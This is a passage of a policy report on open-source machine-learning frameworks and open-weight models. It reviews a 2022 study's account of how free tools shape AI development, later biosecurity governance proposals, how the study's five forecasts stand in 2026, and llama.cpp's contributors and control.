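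Duties would also be hard to enforce. Nearly every open-source license disclaims liability for misuse, as Moulange and colleagues note, and a volunteer project has no list of its users. But an exemption gives up a way to influence AI development. The Act regulates what companies build with PyTorch but not the design choices that, according to the 2022 study, influence what they build.

### Safety methods in popular libraries

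One commenter on the forum summary made a more specific suggestion, which was to add methods for making AI safer to popular open-source libraries. This would lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The commenter's example was TRL, a library for training language models on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of which answers are better. Such training can make a model more polite and honest but, as the commenter conceded, it can also make the model more capable.

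Another commenter asked which traits of a piece of MLOSS determine whether it increases or decreases risk. Everything in this section depends on the answer, which is difficult because the same code can do both, as with TRL. One rough criterion is how much the tool helps a careless developer. Inspect helps very little because it measures models rather than improving them, although good measurements can guide someone who wants a more powerful model. A faster compiler helps careless developers as much as anyone else. By this standard, tools for testing and monitoring are the safest for a government to support.

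Adding a safety method to a library works only if people leave it switched on. Moulange and colleagues report that anyone could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, by deleting one line of code. If a filter gets in the way and is this easy to remove, only users who don't mind it will keep it. By contrast, PyTorch's bias toward Nvidia chips lasted because escaping it took years of engineering. Safety features are most likely to last if they save users work, which is also how PyTorch attracted users.

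### How others have used the paper

In the spring of 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 22 citations of Langenkamp and Yue's conference paper, a modest number for a paper nearly four years old in a busy field. Most were in academic work. Besiroglu and colleagues cite it for the finding that free tools create standards. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, lists it near the start of its references, next to a 2007 call for more open-source machine-learning software and the papers that introduced scikit-learn and PyTorch. Both use the paper as a description of how the field works, and neither depends on the idea that open-source software is a lever for AI governance.

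Ostrowski, then a law student at the University of Washington, used the paper in a policy primer, citing it for the history of the frameworks, the hours of debugging that PyTorch Lightning saves and the estimate of $30 billion in value. The primer divides proposed AI laws into rules on development and rules on deployment. A development rule might require a nonprofit to get a license or an audit before it releases an image generator. A deployment rule would hold a user liable for doing something illegal with the generator, such as making sexual images of someone without their consent. Ostrowski favors rules on deployment, arguing that rules on development would crush small open-source projects and leave AI to a few large companies.

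The economic figures give that argument little support. Ostrowski writes that at least $100 "is created" for every dollar invested, which treats the thesis's ratio as cause and effect. The primer also uses "MLOSS" for trained models such as Meta's LLaMA. This turns an estimate of free software's value into a reason to let companies release models freely, even though a model can do harm that a framework can't.

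Ostrowski sees open software as something valuable that regulators might damage, while Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell see it as a tool regulators might use. The views are compatible, since a government could fund Inspect without requiring developers to be licensed. But they imply different policies when a model is so dangerous that punishing the user afterwards would be too late.

### Langenkamp's later work on biology

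Langenkamp deals with that case in the 2023 paper on biological design tools, which are AI models that predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. These tools can speed up vaccine research, but they might one day help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Moulange and colleagues knew of no attempt to misuse one.

The familiar ways to govern AI work badly for biological models. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took four weeks to train on eight chips and cost about $10,000 in 2023 prices, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. A US executive order at the time required developers of biological models to report training runs above 10²³ arithmetic operations. RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰, about 270 times less. Many of the developers are academics or small startups, so regulators also can't rely on development being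 concentrated in a few large companies.

The paper lists 25 possible measures and singles out seven as especially promising:

- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- ways for users to report vulnerabilities
- structured access, in which approved users run a model on the developer's computers without getting a copy
- checks on who the users are
- screening of DNA orders
- security for laboratory equipment
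- the government-funded hosting described above

Several of these measures conflict with the primer that relies on Langenkamp's figures. Ostrowski considers identity checks especially hard on open-source projects, because anyone can download their work. Moulange and colleagues acknowledge that fully open release is incompatible with both structured access and identity checks. They include licenses for developers among their 25 measures but not among the seven they favor. By 2023, then, Langenkamp had put his name to limits on openness for one dangerous class of models. This is consistent with the 2022 work, which used a virus-designing model as its example of something a community should hesitate to release.

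Two of the seven measures, DNA screening and laboratory security, do not involve software. Anyone can copy a design file, but an attacker must still order the physical DNA from a company or make it on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. There are far fewer such companies and machines than copies of a popular program. According to the Foresight Institute's profile, Langenkamp leads work on security standards for benchtop synthesizers at SecureDNA, an organization that screens DNA orders.

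## The 2022 forecasts and the debate over open-weight models

The 2022 study was mostly about the tools for making models, while the limits on openness that Langenkamp supported in 2023 apply to trained models. Much of the debate about openness in AI now concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### What a released model gives away

In the earlier example of a model that predicts rent from an apartment's size, PyTorch is the software that finds the number w. Releasing the weights means publishing that number, say w = 3.3. Anyone who downloads it can predict rents without collecting data or paying for training, and can adapt it to another city with a little more training. But they can't tell from the number 3.3 which apartments it came from, or whether those apartments were typical.

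A framework has little to release besides its source code. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma list eight components of an AI system: weights, computing power, data, source code, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), operating records and controls, applications, and human labor. They think policymakers are wrong to carry over the simple choice between "open" and "closed" from ordinary software, because a developer can open some of these components and keep the rest closed.

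Computing power usually stays scarce even after a model's weights are released. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can easily run PyTorch but could hold only about one percent of K3. People who download K3 avoid the cost of training it but still need a lot of hardware to run it.

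The developer of a released model also has less control over it than a framework's sponsor has over the framework. PyTorch's users need new versions, so whoever writes those versions can influence those users. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, who cannot patch the copies, enforce safeguards on them or recall them.

The developer can still restrict use through the license. K3's license, which Willison (2026) quotes, requires a company that hosts models for others to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause gives Moonshot leverage over established businesses, but it wouldn't deter a criminal.

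These differences affect how far the 2022 research applies to models. Hedfeld (2026), in *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, cites Langenkamp and Yue's conference paper and another work when warning that openness can weaken companies' incentives to invest. That worry fits models better than frameworks. A company that sells access to its model can lose customers by giving the model away, whereas Meta never sold PyTorch.

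### Where attention went after 2022

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell used their dependency map to forecast which tools would matter next. They thought frameworks were no longer a bottleneck and quoted PyTorch's co-creator Soumith Chintala, who said "the next war is compilers for the frameworks". They expected more tools for large pretrained models, including software to run models too big for one computer, track versions and combine several models. They also expected more data tools, with proprietary platforms for the largest datasets and some free software for small ones.

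The forecast about pretrained models has held up well. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face's Model Hub, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. TorchTPU, Google's software for running PyTorch on its own chips, fits the forecast about compilers reasonably well, because that contest was over how to get a framework running on a chip.

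### The five predictions

To make their research more accountable, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell ended the forum summary with five predictions, which they based mostly on intuition. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Prediction | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX are two of the top three deep-learning frameworks outside China in January 2027, according to Papers with Code | 75% | Not yet due, and the named judge has closed |
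| Python is the most popular language for machine learning in 2027 | 90% | Not yet due |
| ONNX becomes the dominant intermediate representation | 70% | Undecided; no measure or date |
| None of the five largest publicly disclosed language models is open sourced between 2023 and 2027 | 80% | Probably wrong if downloadable weights count as open source |
| The three most popular data-tool platforms are largely proprietary as of 2027 | 70% | Not yet due; no measure of popularity |

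The probabilities add up to 3.85, so they expected about one of the five to fail.

The Papers with Code address now redirects to a Hugging Face page of popular papers, and the surviving archives contain nothing added after July 2025, as Coursera explains. nielz_r, in *Reviving Papers with Code*, writes that nobody maintained the site after it was acquired by Meta, which also created PyTorch, one of the frameworks whose popularity the site was to measure. nielz_r, who works at Hugging Face, was building a replacement in 2026 with trending papers and leaderboards. Unless a successor publishes framework shares in January, nobody can settle the first prediction as written. The prediction was cautious anyway, because both frameworks were already in the top three in 2022.

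The evidence on ONNX, the neutral format for moving models between frameworks, is mixed. An ONNX copy of an image model was among the ten most downloaded recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data. But *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes a popular route that doesn't use ONNX, in which people convert a language model's weights to the GGUF format and run them with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers.

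Whether the fourth prediction holds depends partly on the meaning of "disclosed". Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion. Closed models may well be larger, but the leading American companies generally keep their sizes secret, and the prediction counts only disclosed sizes. Kimi would fall outside the top five only if at least five closed models had published sizes above 2.8 trillion. It is also unclear whether an executive's remark in an interview counts as disclosure, and whether two versions of one model take up two places.

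The other word is "open sourced". Artificial Analysis uses "open source" for any model with downloadable weights, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applies the term to K3. Moonshot itself says "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also requires detailed information about the training data. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef told the organization's mailing list that some people thought even the license for the earlier Kimi K2 was incompatible with open source. That license asked only that very large commercial products display the model's name, and K3's restriction on hosting companies goes much further. Willison reports in *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a standard MIT license. A permissive license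 doesn't supply the information about training data that the Initiative requires, however.

The fourth prediction may still come true under the strict definition, but it has probably failed under the looser one. The looser definition seems closer to what Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell had in mind, since their discussion of risk is about whether models are publicly available. They did not foresee that companies would give away some of the largest models. These releases also weaken their suggestion that concentration might make AI easier to regulate.

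### Whether more models mean disproportionately more risk

The argument that risk grows faster than the number of open models is based on counting the pairs of models an attacker could combine. The 851,000 models that Longpre and colleagues studied form about 362 billion pairs.

Many of these models are closely related, which leaves far fewer meaningful combinations. If 20 models are of only five kinds, they form 190 pairs but only 10 combinations of different kinds, and adding 20 more copies would not increase that number. Risk grows faster than the number of models only if the new models add abilities that are dangerous in combination.

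Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell were thinking of someone who joins models that handle different types of data, such as text and images. Kimi K3 handles both by itself. As single models become more general, the risk depends more on what the most capable open model can do and less on how many models there are. This means one release could raise the risk sharply, but it also suggests that cautious release norms should concentrate on the few most capable models.

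Defenders might combine models, using one to look for flaws in a program and another to fix them. They can also use closed models that refuse to help attackers. How much this helps depends on the threat. A software company can release a fix within hours, but a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer to develop and distribute.

### Whether open weights spread power

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) argues that closed models leave AI's benefits with a few companies and countries, while open ones bring affordable tools to poorer nations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an obvious interest in this conclusion but offers some good evidence. At its release, K3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis' tests of overall intelligence, behind two closed American models. Access through Moonshot cost a third as much as access to one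 of them, Anthropic's Fable 5. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the day of its release, though most charged the same price.

Open weights also protect users from being cut off. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that K3 launched a month after Fable and Mythos were withdrawn. No government could cut off people who had K3 on their own machines in the same way. For the same reason, a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are public.

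David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the opposing case in *Nature* in 2024. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, even a completely open model does not let people participate meaningfully while a few firms control the computing power for training and running models. The firms able to train the largest models also rent out the computers, so a startup that builds on a free model may end up paying Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run it.

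Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, makes a similar argument and extends it to frameworks, which help Meta and Google shape how developers work. Atkinson quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that PyTorch had become the industry standard, and that this had been valuable because outside developers' work fits easily into Meta's systems. This statement by the head of PyTorch's sponsor directly supports the 2022 account of why companies pay for free tools.

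Atkinson also notes that Microsoft's market value rose from $1.7 trillion in late 2022 to $3.66 trillion in November 2025, and that the other large technology companies made similar gains. These companies prospered alongside open models, but they might have prospered even more without them.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Open weights let more people use and adapt an existing model, and let more companies sell access to it, but they give little help to someone who wants to train the next one. Size also limits how widely they are used. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged about 20 billion parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues, but the median was only 406 million, so a typical download was thousands of times smaller than K3.

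*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the best figures on who makes the open models that people choose, covering 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues count each user once a day per model, and for most comparisons ignore downloads of models more than a year old, because automated systems keep fetching old models that nobody is using. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share for companies of all countries fell from 69 to 37 percent, while the share for independent users rose from about 17 to 39 percent.

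Chinese companies then gained market share. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14 percent. Longpre and colleagues also calculate a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal competitors. The index fell for several years as the market spread out, then began to rise again in 2025 as some of it concentrated around new leaders.

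Xinhua gives a much larger Chinese share, 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026. Part of the difference may be real growth, and part may come from how downloads are assigned to countries. Longpre and colleagues list independent users and international online groups separately, although much of what those groups distribute is repackaged work by Chinese or American companies. Downloads are also an imperfect guide to use, and open models are only part of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue.

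Meanwhile, the models people downloaded became less open. In 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 the figure was 39 percent, and for the first time, downloads of models that were only open-weight exceeded downloads of models that met the Open Source Initiative's standard on data. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which benefits from the growth of open models, but this finding does little to promote the company.

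### Who controls the software that runs open models

Lee, Li and Widder's study of llama.cpp comes closest to the subject of the 2022 research, though it does not cite that research. When Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, its code for running them used PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, so users needed an expensive Nvidia card. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run the models on ordinary processors. The program stores each parameter in as few as 4 bits instead of the usual 16. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14 and fits in a laptop's memory.

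Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals wrote about 65 percent of the changes in the early months and about 30 percent by 2026, when companies and the core team wrote most of the rest. The whole project grew over this period, so individuals did not necessarily contribute less.

Chip makers had an obvious reason to take part, because a chip that llama.cpp doesn't support is of little use to people who run models at home. The project now supports 17 types of hardware interface. These are the figures for the main companies' chips:

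| Chip maker | Accepted changes for its chips | Share of labeled downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | about 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | about 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | fewer | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | fewer | 0.5% |

Nvidia leads here too, but by less than in data centers, where it takes 80 to 90 percent of revenue from AI chips. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the code for its chips. The most active individual contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads added thin layers of code that translate Nvidia's commands into their own, so they could benefit from everyone else's work on Nvidia support.

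Nvidia put more effort into Vulkan, an interface meant to work with any company's graphics chips. By 2026 its staff wrote about half of the Vulkan changes. One Nvidia employee added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor promptly asked whether a version for all chips could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as an incumbent making a neutral standard favor its own products. The change sped up Nvidia chips without disabling any others, so the harm is in what other chipmakers may have to do to keep up.

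In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, and the code kept its permissive license. Investors had supported Gerganov's company since 2023, but their money was not a lasting way to pay for maintenance. Hugging Face already hosted most of the models that people run with llama.cpp, and its staff had written code for downloading those models and converting them to GGUF. Hugging Face now influences where users find a model, how they convert it and which software runs it.

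Much of this matches the 2022 account. Chip makers compete over defaults, a sponsor gains influence without charging, and prominent contributors end up on its payroll. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell used Hugging Face's choice of which chips to support as an example of indirect control. But the data end about a month after the takeover, too early to show whether Hugging Face uses its position against anyone. It has reason to be careful, since its investors include rival chip makers and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid depending on one of them. The example of llama.cpp also suggests that control over a default can be less secure than it looks, since the project exists because one programmer found a way to do without PyTorch and Nvidia.

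Lee and colleagues propose three policies. First, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could study how dependent people have become on particular formats and download sites, using its power to demand information from companies. This would cost little and provide information about private agreements, which code records don't reveal.

Their second proposal would require developers who release models above a certain size to supply conversion tools and tested code for at least one type of chip besides Nvidia's. They justify it by comparing model developers, who typically contributed nothing to llama.cpp's support for their own models, with hardware vendors, whom they credit with a median of 40 changes per interface. But the 40 includes changes by anybody, and volunteers and the core team did much of that work. Counted the same way, the figure for a family of models is 5. The rule would also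 be hard to apply where it matters most, because Chinese companies designed more of the supported models than any other group and many are beyond the FTC's reach. An American developer could avoid the rule by not releasing the weights.

The third proposal is public funding to maintain inference software, the code that runs trained models, similar to an existing National Science Foundation program for open-source projects. This would address the weakness that led Gerganov's team to Hugging Face. A grant could be smaller than a large company's offer, as long as it paid enough maintainers to give the project an alternative.
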